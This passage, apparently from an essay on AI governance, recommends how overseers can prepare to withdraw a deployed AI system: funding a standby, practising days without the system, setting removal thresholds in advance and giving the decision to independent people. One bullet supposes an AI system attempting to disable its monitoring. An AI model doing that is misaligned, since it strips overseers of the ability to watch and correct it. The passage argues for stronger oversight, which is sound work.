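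- **Keep a replacement in use.** A system from another supplier could handle a small part of the real work. Suppose an unprepared switch would cost $5 million and a prepared one $1 million. A standby that costs $100,000 a year is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 2.5% a year.
- **Practise doing without the system.** Bennedsen and colleagues had to rely on hospital stays to measure what a CEO's absence costs. Overseers can switch an AI system off for a planned day and measure the losses. If staff can no longer do essential work without it, they will find out before an emergency.
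- **Set the grounds for removal in advance.** Boards may delay a dismissal until they can justify it in public. A written threshold, such as one confirmed attempt to disable monitoring, would give overseers a justification before the damage is obvious.
- **Give the decision to people who did not choose the system.** They have less reason to defend it. They should see evaluators' unredacted findings and have the authority to withdraw the system, even if the replacement is less capable.
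- **Tell users how a retirement will work.** They need notice, a tested alternative and a reason they can examine. For an urgent safety problem, the explanation may have to follow the withdrawal, but OpenAI's board showed in 2023 how quickly support can collapse when none arrives.
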